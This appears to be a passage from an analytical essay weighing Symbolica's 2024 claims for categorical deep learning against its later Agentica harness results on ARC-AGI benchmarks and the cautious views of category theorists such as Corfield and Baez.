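These results are relevant to the bitter lesson, though the structure Agentica adds is ordinary software. Agentica added 21 points to Opus 4.5 and only 6 to Opus 4.6, but in both cases it removed about 30% of the remaining failures, so the extra structure still helped as the models improved, at a higher cost per puzzle. The two models ran with different settings, so the similar percentages may be a coincidence. But a few months of general progress helped more than the added structure did, since Opus 4.6 alone scored 29 points more than Opus 4.5 with Agentica, at less than half the cost.

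Agentica made a bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports a score of 36.08% on the public games for Opus 4.6 with Agentica, compared with 0.25% for Opus 4.6 alone. The run with Agentica also cost less, at $1,005 compared with $8,900. The software around a model can therefore greatly affect its results.

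None of this tests what Morgan promised in 2024. Agentica's results depend on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the kind Symbolica had set out to replace, and neither of the company's posts about the results mentions category theory. Symbolica's *Neural + Symbolic* still describes research on a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture", but the blog reports no results from it.

### What a company's record can show

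Symbolica's record is weak evidence about categorical deep learning, and the split makes it weaker. A company can fail for reasons unrelated to its mathematics, such as a dispute between its founder and its researchers, or succeed with a product that doesn't use the mathematics.

The split makes the lack of a published verifiable network weaker evidence against the approach, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone gave the approach a 30% chance of producing verifiable networks. They also thought there was a 50% chance that Symbolica would have published one by now if the approach works, and a 5% chance that it would have published something that looked like one if it doesn't. Seeing no such publication should lower the 30% to about 18%. If the split reduced the 50% to 10%, the 30% would fall only to about 29%, because the company would probably have published nothing either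 way.

The 2024 statements were far too confident. Morgan said he was "exceedingly confident" that the models would outperform the transformer, but the main public account of the approach at the time was a position paper with no experiments. A published network with a proof that outsiders could check would have been much better evidence than the funding or Morgan's confidence.

### What category theorists expected

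Category theorists have often been more cautious than the company. Corfield (2007), in *Category Theory in Machine Learning*, saw no sign of an imminent breakthrough and concluded that there were "no sure fire bets". He thought probability theory was one of the most promising routes.

Corfield also speculated that category theory might help encode invariances in kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two inputs are. Shifting an image of a 3 by two pixels changes many pixel values, so a common kernel rates the two images as very different, which does little to help a classifier label both as 3. The problem was important, and researchers later built such symmetries into deep networks, but they mostly used groups rather than category theory.

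In April 2024, Baez wrote that some category theorists were worried about hype around Symbolica, but that he was more worried about what would happen if the technology worked. Later that month, Kimmey (2024), in *Discussion*, asked category theorists what they thought of the position paper. Baez replied that it was "a sketch of a plan", not a recipe for machine learning, and that he expected commercial results to take at least a year or two. He based his advice on about 14 years of applying category theory to scientific modelling, a project that took off only in the last four, after he joined a group of epidemiologists and computer scientists.

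In June 2025, a commenter on Baez's post about Symbolica asked which concrete machine learning problems categories were solving. Baez answered that he thought category theory was "better at solving abstract problems in machine learning".
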